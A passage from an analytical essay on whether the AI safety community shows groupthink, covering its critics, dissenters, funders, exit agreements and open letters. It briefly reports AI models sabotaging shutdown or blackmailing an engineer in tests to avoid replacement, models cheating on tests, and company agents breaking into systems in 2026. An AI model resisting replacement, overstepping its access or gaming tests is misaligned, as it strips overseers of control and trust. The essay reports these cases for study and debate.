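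Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity rather than the reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the survey, knew the vocabulary and were worried, so their presence alone may account for part of the correlation.

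Two other results count against ignorance as the main explanation. Half the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many accepted a version of the idea without knowing its name. Field also gave each person a short text to read. Some texts warned of the dangers of technology, and one was an ordinary news article. None changed people's opinions much, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Field still concluded that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises". The survey gives little support to that conclusion, and a safety researcher who relied on the conclusion could easily stop listening to informed critics.

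The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than other respondents with standard ideas in machine learning, but few people would accept this as a reason to ignore them. About three quarters of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so even among people who think the dangers are exaggerated, many think they are real.

#### The Mechanize essay

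In November 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It is a severe attack on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

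Barnett and colleagues first object that the book offers parables instead of evidence. An online appendix lists bad behaviour by real models, such as blackmail in a test and antisemitic outbursts. They reply that people also blackmail one another and hate Jews, so these cases suggest human motives rather than alien ones. They also do not accept the suggestion that a friendly model might be acting. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everybody, which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

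Their second objection concerns an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can change only genes, which don't contain what a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they compare training to upbringing. A child raised where everyone thinks charging interest is wrong will very probably think so too.

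Finally, Barnett and colleagues reject the claim that humanity will get only one try. They argue that AI systems will probably pass through a long period in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. Developers could find and correct faults during that period. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science.

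On the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the first replies said that Yudkowsky's early essays had "unsurprisingly" anticipated the demand for empirical evidence, and linked to a page about "logical rudeness", but did not say what his answer was. The next replies were better. One person argued that some dangers will not appear until models are very capable, so the absence of evidence now proves little, and that when researchers do produce laboratory demonstrations, critics dismiss them as artificial. Another thought the dispute over alien motives was beside the point, because a human with superhuman intelligence and selfish aims would also be dangerous. A third, who had heard Yudkowsky and Soares on podcasts, also wanted more empirical evidence from them and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines.

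The reply about human motives is strong because it describes a danger that exists even if the essay's main factual claim is true. Barnett and colleagues have a good point about testability, but they chose the most extreme book in the field. Paul Christiano and many others expect a gradual transition much like the one in the essay, and still think the risk is serious.

### Which sceptical predictions have held up?

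Sceptics have been right about some things, so busy people have reason to keep listening to them. But some of their predictions failed badly. In January 2022, LeCun said on a podcast that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

LeCun also gave a mathematical argument that language models were doomed. A model writes one word at a time, and if each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words would be right about 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 words about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a model can never recover from a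 mistake. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning and often correct their own errors. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Marcus published the article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 the following spring, so the title now looks wrong. Marcus replies that he meant specific weaknesses, such as a tendency to make things up, and that some later gains came from giving models tools like calculators and computer code, which he had recommended. He was roughly right in forecasting that in 2024 several companies would match GPT-4, a price war would break out, profits would be modest, there would be no great leap, and no one would find a reliable way to stop models inventing facts.

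Other claims remain open. LeCun still holds that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and no agreed test would settle the question. Field reports that he puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent, an estimate nobody can yet check. In 2022, Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks that AI would have to master by the end of 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI has progressed much faster on the proofs than on the cooking.

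The evidence on LeCun's claim about the drive to dominate is mixed. In tests, several models have sabotaged their own shutdown or blackmailed an engineer to avoid replacement, although nobody had deliberately given them the goal of surviving. This is roughly what Russell predicted. But researchers designed the blackmail scenario to leave the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and the models may have been imitating stories about rogue machines.

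In their Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues wrote that models had become dramatically more controllable over successive versions. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are hard to reconcile with steadily improving control. But the companies noticed the problem, paused some of their work and added safeguards, as the essay predicted. None of the agents is known to have been planning to kill anyone. Barnett and colleagues had also named cheating on tests as one of the more plausible future risks because it was already happening.

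The essay's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear predictions in advance is too strong. In 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more, while Christiano put it at 8 percent. Yudkowsky was closer. But he was predicting how fast AI would improve, and the result is not evidence about whether AI systems have alien motives, the claim that Barnett and colleagues wanted to test.

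The sceptics' record is a reason to give less weight to what LeCun and Marcus say models will never do, but not to ignore their other arguments. If LeCun was wrong about the limits of language models, danger may be closer than he thinks, but his view that engineers can add safeguards as they go does not depend on those limits. There is even less reason to discount the ethics scholars, because most of them were describing harms that had already happened.

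### Hostility in the other direction

Critics of AI safety have produced stereotypes of their own. In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres described what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and singularitarians expected technology to transform human life, and cosmists hoped that humanity would spread through the universe and merge with its machines. According to Gebru and Torres, these overlapping movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, share its ideas about intelligence, and promise a utopia while warning of an apocalypse. They argue that this warning has encouraged believers to build powerful AI before anyone else does.

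Parts of this account are well founded. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email he sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. The belief that responsible people must build powerful AI before others do influenced OpenAI and Anthropic.

But a movement's ancestry doesn't determine whether its current arguments are right. Eugenicists also contributed a great deal to statistics, and nobody rejects a correlation coefficient for that reason. The label also covers both people who want to build superhuman AI as soon as possible and people who want to ban it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that oversimplified stories spread when the two fields ignore each other, such as the belief that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism. Silva and Oduro come close to using the account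 in place of an answer to Tegmark. They call it no surprise that a field with roots in eugenics does not consider discrimination catastrophic enough to address. Tegmark had given a different reason, that extinction would end everything else, which they could have rebutted directly. They also criticise AI ethics for treating practical harms as abstract philosophy, so they are not blind partisans.

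Sceptics have been equally scornful. LeCun has compared belief in AI doom to an apocalyptic religion, and told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." Barnett and colleagues also made the comparison with religion, but only after several pages of argument, and they warned readers not to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders.

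When both sides caricature each other, groupthink on one side is a less convincing explanation, because rivalry alone can produce the same behaviour. In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. Within days the groups were insulting each other and raiding each other's cabins. They became friendlier once they had to work together on tasks such as restoring the camp's water supply. The boys didn't need mistaken beliefs about the other group beforehand to become hostile, though the researchers encouraged the conflict, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often rivalry has this effect. Safety and ethics researchers also compete for grants, press coverage and the attention of governments.

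Safety researchers may also be hostile to critics because the critics were hostile to them. The LessWrong commenter gave Gebru's own opposition as the reason for not engaging with her, and someone whom critics have linked to eugenics may avoid them simply because the conversation would be unpleasant. Anyone who blames groupthink for the stereotype would have to show that safety researchers held it before the quarrel began, or that they also hold it about polite critics.

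The symmetry does not excuse either side, since two rival groups can both suffer from groupthink. A funder who misjudges a whole field may leave it without money, whereas a funder loses little if an ethics scholar misjudges them. The people who write the companies' safety frameworks have similar power, and they are the sort of small group that Janis studied. Somebody could investigate their decision to leave out discrimination. So far, nobody has produced evidence of what they said about ethics scholars when they made it. They may have thought that existing law and other teams in the company already dealt with discrimination.

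### Grading the symptom

Stereotyping of AI ethics scholars is **partly present**. Some members of the community have used their description of these critics as a reason not to answer them, and at least one prominent researcher dismissed the critics' concerns without addressing them. But others publicly objected to this treatment, and rivalry explains the hostility at least as well as groupthink does.

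Stereotyping of machine-learning sceptics is **not shown**. "Denialism" is an unfair name for a position that most of its holders can defend, and one early reply to the Mechanize essay dismissed it without an argument. However, well-known safety researchers debated LeCun, tested Marcus's examples and bet against his forecasts, which shows that they thought these critics' arguments were worth answering.

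## Are dissenters pressed and unwelcome facts kept out?

Dissenting members of a community are harder to caricature than outside critics, because their colleagues know they have read the arguments. Two of Janis's symptoms, direct pressure and mindguards, concern how a group treats these internal dissenters.

A mindguard takes it upon himself to keep out facts that might shake the group's confidence in what it is doing. A company lawyer who blocks an embarrassing paper is doing a paid job, and would do it even if the staff disliked one another and agreed on nothing. Only the mindguard's conduct is evidence of groupthink, though the public loses the information in both cases.

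### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, the critic of "value-alignment", published *Democratising Risk* with Luke Kemp. She worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that research on existential risk depended on moral and empirical assumptions that others could misuse to justify extreme security measures. They called the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" and objected that most people do not share its vision of a good future. They wanted researchers to study human extinction separately from the question of which future would be best, and to give the public more say over policy recommendations.

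Cremer (2021) announced the paper in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, and described how colleagues had received it. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many argued fairly and improved the paper. Others accused her and Kemp of bad intentions, and some, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, the same people had told her that the community welcomed criticism. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She did not name anyone or say how they had tried to stop the paper, and she said she did not know whether the fear of funders was justified.

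Several funders answered in the comments. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what the paper's authors had gone through and offered to pay for more criticism of longtermism. Another grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against them or their institutions. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for the organization. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it was also interested in funding critiques.

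If the funders were telling the truth, the senior scholars intervened without being asked, as mindguards do. But by Cremer's account they were worried about money, whereas a mindguard wants to protect his colleagues from doubt. The funders' promises are also hard to check, because a grantmaker who marks down a critic's application need not tell anyone, and may sincerely believe that the application was weak. *Doing EA Better* reports that its contributors repeatedly saw grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the scientists were not "value-aligned" enough.

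Some readers thought the reviewers might just have disliked a bad paper. One, who used the name Rubi, complained that the paper asserted its criticisms without arguing for them and ignored obvious replies. Rubi also asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". Another reader said the paper misrepresented Nick Bostrom, who had defended extreme surveillance only on the assumption that new technology would otherwise very probably devastate civilisation. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, where its effect depended on how readers interpreted it. The readers' objections are reasonable grounds for requesting revisions, but they don't explain warnings about funders.

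Cremer also complained that reviewers had demanded far more proof from her and Kemp than from authors with orthodox views. That probably happens in most fields. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent journal reviewers manuscripts with identical methods but different results, and they rated the methods higher when the results matched their opinions.

#### The missing co-author

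Forum users later learned that Émile Torres, the critic of longtermism, had worked on an early version of the paper, and some felt misled. Many people in the movement considered Torres dishonest and hostile, so a reviewer who reacted badly to a paper by Torres might have been objecting to Torres rather than to criticism in general.

Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, replied that the people in her story had seen only the later drafts, which she and Kemp had written, and had not known about Torres. She said that she and Kemp had ended the collaboration because they wanted a different tone and because Torres had already published much of the first draft as a short book. She admitted that they had also worried about how readers would react to Torres's name. If her account is right, hostility to Torres can't explain the pressure. Still, she had left Torres's involvement out of her story, and many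 readers judging how the reviewers had behaved would have wanted to know about it.

*Doing EA Better* offers a little support, saying that the affair caused serious conflict inside Kemp's centre for much of 2021, but its contributors are anonymous and cite no documents. Nobody seems to have published the messages in which scholars urged the two not to go ahead, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were friendly advice or threats.

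The attempt to stop the paper failed, and Cremer and Kemp did not become outcasts. Cremer wrote that people in the movement had been kind to her since it came out, though she had sent MacAskill's team proposals for reform and never heard back. In May 2023 their institutes held a joint workshop on pluralism, and researchers who attended admitted in a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field had not yet achieved the diversity it needed. In September 2024 the paper reappeared as a chapter in an anthology edited at Kemp's own centre (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

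### The deleted post and information hazards

The best-known case of censorship in the community began in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI built to help humanity might punish people who had known that it was possible but had not helped to create it. The punishment could not change the past, but Roko reasoned that predicting it might frighten people into helping.

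According to IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, angrily called Roko an idiot and said that someone at his institute had suffered terrible nightmares over a similar idea. The post was removed, and he banned the subject for several years. The community's own wiki article, *Roko's basilisk*, describes the ban as part of a general policy against spreading information hazards and concedes that it backfired, because other websites took an interest in the topic. The article also explains that the threat is weak because an AI would have a reason to carry it out only if it and its victims shared a great deal of information and trust, which they do not appear to.

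Yudkowsky later said he had never believed the argument. He thought that ideas of this type might hurt someone and could not benefit anyone. Members were still arguing about the deletion in 2026. One who was associated with the institute when the post was deleted thought Yudkowsky had overreacted to a post much like others being discussed then. Someone else replied that people who think they have invented a harmful idea should not publish it.

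The ban was clumsy, but it is a poor example of mindguarding. Roko's argument did not cast doubt on the institute's plans, and anyone who believed it would have had a reason to donate more. Yudkowsky also made his decision openly. The ban was probably worst for the readers whom the post had frightened, since nobody could explain to them on the site why they needn't worry.

#### When is it right to withhold information?

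In a 2011 paper, Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading *true* information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. A recipe for a deadly virus would qualify, but an invalid argument, strictly speaking, would not, even if it upsets people.

Cremer had asked the movement to stop classifying everything as an information hazard. One reader of her post said that people should argue against ideas rather than suppress them, and another asked whether that included directions for making untraceable poisons. A third replied that those were instructions, while the dispute was about arguments. This distinction settles many cases, because a good rebuttal can undo the harm of a bad argument but can't stop someone from following instructions that work.

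In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American government advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then approved revised versions of both papers a few months later. The main conclusion, that such a virus was possible, was already public. The board wanted to withhold only the method, gave its reason, and had no need to protect the laboratories' theories. Similarly, people who find security flaws in software often tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days.

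Secrecy is more worrying when it covers the evidence for a group's own beliefs. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would not publish most of its new research without a particular reason to, partly because the results might help people build dangerous AI. Two years later it reported that this line of research had largely failed. Its leaders deserve credit for saying so, but until then donors and other researchers had to take the work on trust, and nobody outside the institute could have noticed the problem.

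Jessica Taylor, who worked at the institute until 2017, gave a more troubling example in 2021. She wrote that someone had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the subject seriously might make it arrive sooner. Critics can check the reasoning behind such an estimate, which bears directly on how urgent the community's work is. If her account is accurate, a norm meant to keep dangerous technical instructions secret had shielded a belief from scrutiny. But this is one person's recollection, and members have since published many such forecasts, including some that put powerful AI decades away.

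### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had much stronger means of keeping people quiet. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth millions of dollars.

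Daniel Kokotajlo was one employee who refused. He worked on the governance team and had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. By refusing, he expected to give up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. A few days later, Piper published company documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. They included incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel or restrict former employees' shares. The documents also showed that the company had given some people only seven days to sign and had warned those who hesitated that refusing could affect their equity. Altman may have signed the papers without reading them closely.

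OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. It also removed that promise from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that other OpenAI agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to the authorities. OpenAI said that its policies protected such reports.

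Such promises are common in American severance agreements, in which employers offer extra money for silence. OpenAI's version was harsher because the company threatened to take away pay people had already earned. Anthropic had used the usual form. In mid-2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and that some of the wording left people unsure whether they could mention the clauses. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company was ending the practice and would not enforce the old clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

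The agreements put pressure on dissenters. But OpenAI imposed the same terms on everyone who left, including people who had never disagreed with a colleague, and it did so to protect its business. The agreements are also a reason to be careful with evidence from before May 2024, because a former employee who said nothing critical about OpenAI may have had no complaints or may have kept quiet to avoid losing a lot of money.

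### What researchers may publish

Current employees need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that during the company's review process, most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. He thought the review influenced research long before a paper reached it, because researchers avoided projects they did not expect to clear. He would not give his name because he feared professional retaliation. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial demands, but suspected that this would be harder now.

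Others have spoken under their own names. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and said its limits on publishing were one reason. He thought some limits were reasonable, and had helped write several versions of the policy, but the limits had become too much for him. In December 2025, Wired reported that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues as he left OpenAI that its economic research was turning into advocacy. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied to staff that OpenAI was an actor in the world as well as a research institution, so it should work on solutions and not only publish findings about problems.

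A company can legitimately review papers to protect trade secrets or customers' data, or because a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards may be dangerous to publish. None of these reasons justifies the double standard that a former researcher described to Transformer, in which optimistic claims about AI were favoured. But that double standard would hardly protect a belief in catastrophe.

### Votes, membership and grants

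Forums and funders can filter out dissent without telling anyone to be quiet. Votes on the Effective Altruism Forum determine which posts people see, and Will Aldred, one of its users, thinks that authors write what they expect others to vote for. The contested post he was discussing is partly evidence against this, since it had a score of 85 even though more readers disagreed with it than agreed. The forum now lets people vote separately on whether a comment is worthwhile and whether it is right. *Doing EA Better* praised this change but called it too small, and asked for equal votes for everyone and a way to sort comments by how controversial they are. It received a score of 261, so established users at least did not vote it out of sight.

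Pseudonyms provide some protection on the forum, though users on both sides have tried to identify their opponents. One person insinuated that Rubi was a senior researcher who had criticised a draft of "Democratising Risk". Both the researcher and Rubi denied it. In another thread, a defender of the movement wrongly guessed that a pseudonymous critic was Cremer. He apologised, and the moderators asked him to stay out of that critic's threads.

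The Alignment Forum's rule is stricter than a voting system. Someone who wants to join can earn members' trust by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, so members judge the work of critics who want to challenge their ideas. Academic journals have much the same problem, since editors choose reviewers from a field's established members. Familiarity may matter more than opinion. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was far easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". This habit keeps out strangers whatever they believe.

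#### A dominant funder

Cremer wanted more funders, and some readers who disliked her paper agreed. Suppose the only grantmaker is biased and rejects 60 percent of sound projects that criticise its views. If three grantmakers shared that bias but judged independently, only about 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of those projects would go unfunded. If two of the three copied the first, the figure would return to 60 percent.

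Having several independent funders would also make rejection more informative. Suppose each grantmaker rejects 90 percent of bad projects and 60 percent of sound ones. A bad project is then only 1.5 times as likely as a sound one to be rejected by a given grantmaker, so an applicant learns little from one rejection. A bad project is about 3.4 times as likely as a sound one to be rejected by three grantmakers who decide independently. In a field with one large donor, applicants and their colleagues can't easily tell whether an idea was rejected because it was bad or because it was unwelcome.

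Readers disagreed about how far a funder should go to support its critics. Rubi thought grantmakers had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Several people found that alarming. One replied that it was fair to stop funding someone who keeps producing bad work, but that it is hard to separate judging the work's quality from disagreeing with its conclusions. Nobody had a good solution to this problem, which every grantmaker faces, including governments.

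In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding several areas of work, including the community around LessWrong. The organisation that runs LessWrong, whose head, Oliver Habryka, had often criticised leaders of effective altruism, lost an important source of money. But the decision applied to whole areas rather than to him, and Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Good Ventures with his wife, said he wanted to reduce the risks to his reputation and the demands on his attention. LessWrong survived on gifts from other donors. The episode is weak evidence that critics are punished, but it shows how much the community's funding can depend on one couple's preferences.

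### What has happened to critics?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest case of a critic who lost his job. OpenAI dismissed him from its Superalignment team in April 2024, officially for a leak. He had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment, and says it contained nothing sensitive. He also says that he received a formal warning after giving directors a memo he had written, which called the company's defences against foreign spies badly inadequate, and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the company's records. He later wrote a widely read essay about AI and started an investment fund.

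Kokotajlo did well too, becoming the lead author of *AI 2027*, one of the most discussed forecasts in the field. Helen Toner, whom Altman had tried to remove from OpenAI's board after her paper, continued to work on AI policy at Georgetown. But these people were criticising a company, and much of the AI safety community agreed with them. Someone who argues that AI is much less dangerous than the community believes is a better test.

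In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long essay on LessWrong arguing that donors should not support the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay was the site's highest-scoring post for years, and the institute's director agreed with many of its points. Karnofsky later came to share the community's concern about AI and directed large sums to addressing it, so his later influence does not show that people who remain sceptics can succeed in the community.

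Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI would be easy to control, and they did not change their minds. Pope's detailed attack on Yudkowsky's case for doom received a high score on LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy funded Belrose's research on how neural networks work. Cremer reported that the FTX Future Fund had been interested in several projects she cared about, though its collapse ended the chance of funding. These examples are easy to find because the critics succeeded. A graduate student who drops an unpopular idea after a discouraging conversation leaves no public record, so the published cases probably make the community look more tolerant than it is.

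### Self-censorship

*Doing EA Better* says that its anonymous contributors each reached most of its criticisms alone, then found in conversation that others agreed. It also says that critics learn to pose as confused newcomers asking questions. Several people thanked Cremer privately for saying what they would not. These accounts show that some members hide their doubts, but not how many. There seems to be no published survey of a representative sample of AI safety researchers on this question. The nearest comparison is with universities. The free-speech group FIRE surveyed more than 6,000 American academics in 2024 and found that 35 percent had recently toned down their writing to avoid controversy. That survey was mostly about politics, but it suggests that a fair amount of self-censorship would not make AI safety unusual. Silence is also hard to measure, because frightened people may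 not trust a survey, and people who have talked themselves out of their doubts will truthfully report having none. When a reader challenged the contributors to *Doing EA Better* to name other critics who had suffered, they replied, correctly, that a chilling effect leaves few examples, but this means that a lack of examples can't count against their claim.

### Grading the three symptoms

Direct pressure on dissenters is **partly present**. OpenAI threatened to take departing employees' shares if they would not promise silence, but its motive was commercial. Cremer and Kemp say that senior colleagues tried to stop their paper, but their account is one-sided, and the colleagues feared funders who publicly welcomed criticism.

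Mindguards are **not shown**. Employers and a forum's founder certainly withheld information, but for reasons other than protecting a group's confidence. The scholars who warned Cremer and Kemp came closer to being mindguards, since they seem to have acted without instructions, but by Cremer's account they were afraid for their funding. Taylor's story fits Janis's description best, but a second witness is needed to confirm it.

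Self-censorship is **partly present**. Enough people have described their own silence to show that it happens, but most of them say they were afraid of losing money or work. That fear explains their silence at least as well as loyalty to the group does.

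## Do open letters show more agreement than there is?

Some AI safety researchers say they hide their doubts, which could give their colleagues what Janis called the illusion of unanimity. Open letters can instead mislead outsiders, who may see a long list of names and overestimate how much the signatories agree.

Suppose five of the eight members of a committee doubt a plan, but each of the five thinks the other seven support it. The committee has the symptom Janis called the illusion of unanimity. If all eight know about the doubts and publish a statement that omits them, they may mislead the public, but they don't have this symptom, because they know they disagree.

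### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March, makes many demands in about 600 words. It calls for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies do not act quickly. It also calls for new regulators, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm that AI causes. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI.

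Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no estimate of the risk and no proposal for reducing it. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed the statement, though none of them had signed the March letter.

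The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories would lift the prohibition only once there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for building it. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry, but not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. The signature count on the institute's website later passed 134,000, but anyone could add a name.

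Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until no one could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it.

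Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the letter's wide support to careful wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he pointed out that the organisers had separated preparing to intervene from intervening, written "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", and avoided spelling out the danger of extinction. He would have preferred the letter to mention an option to "stop", but thought the word would have lost it many signatures.

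Dean Ball's choices show how wording can affect who signs. In October 2025 he argued publicly against the superintelligence statement, partly because he thought only a dangerously powerful global body could enforce the prohibition it called for. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought having no plan for one would be negligent. His new job and the events of that summer may also have influenced him.

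A scientific paper leaves less room for vagueness than an open letter. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence suggests AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

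Much of their argument depends on a quantity called *r*, which compares the growth of the automated research workforce with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they call the uncertainty substantial. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. If they must, Chan and colleagues report that, according to the limited data available, a shortage of computing power would prevent the explosion.

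Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for one. They also show readers where the evidence is weak. Pachocki and Clark also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says only that there is "a real risk" of runaway progress.

Signature totals can't show which wording was most popular, because the texts were open to different groups. The public could sign both of the Future of Life Institute's statements, but only company staff could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and a paper lists only its authors. The range of signatories is more informative. The heads of the three leading companies signed the 2023 sentence, which committed them to nothing, but did not sign the two texts that would have restricted their work. The 2023 sentence's vagueness about what to do seems to have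 mattered more than its brevity, since the superintelligence statement is almost as short.

### Eighty opinions and one sentence

Suppose that 80 researchers sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Twenty of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 1 percent, thirty at 5 percent, twenty at 20 percent and ten at 90 percent. All of them can sign honestly, because even a 1 percent chance that everyone dies deserves as much attention as a pandemic. Their median estimate is 5 percent, but the ten highest estimates raise the average to about 18 percent. They would disagree about almost any policy, since those at 90 percent would probably want everybody to stop building powerful AI, while those at 1 percent might be satisfied with careful testing.

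Readers of the list also don't know how many people declined. The list would look the same whether the organisers asked 100 researchers and four out of five signed, or asked 2,000 and one in 25 signed.

Andrew Trask roughly estimated the share of each lab's staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* by comparing the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, or about 4 percent overall. The headcounts include people who do no research, and Mowshowitz thought a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed. The other 96 percent may have disagreed, never seen the letter, worried about their managers or disliked open letters in general. A copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom signed anonymously.

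The signatories' comments varied nearly as much as the opinions of the 80 imaginary researchers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the world to be able to impose an indefinite ban at short notice. Another colleague, Vie McCoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a future with many superintelligent machines.

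### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

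Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but saw that the famous names could attract attention. One person had not read the whole letter. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, hoped it would give companies an excuse to be careful. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to notice.

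The signatories' fears varied as much as their motives. Some worried about propaganda, convincing phishing emails, or people growing too attached to chatbots. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, mentioned criminals who clone a voice to fake a kidnapping. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about AI's existential risks. Rosman said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

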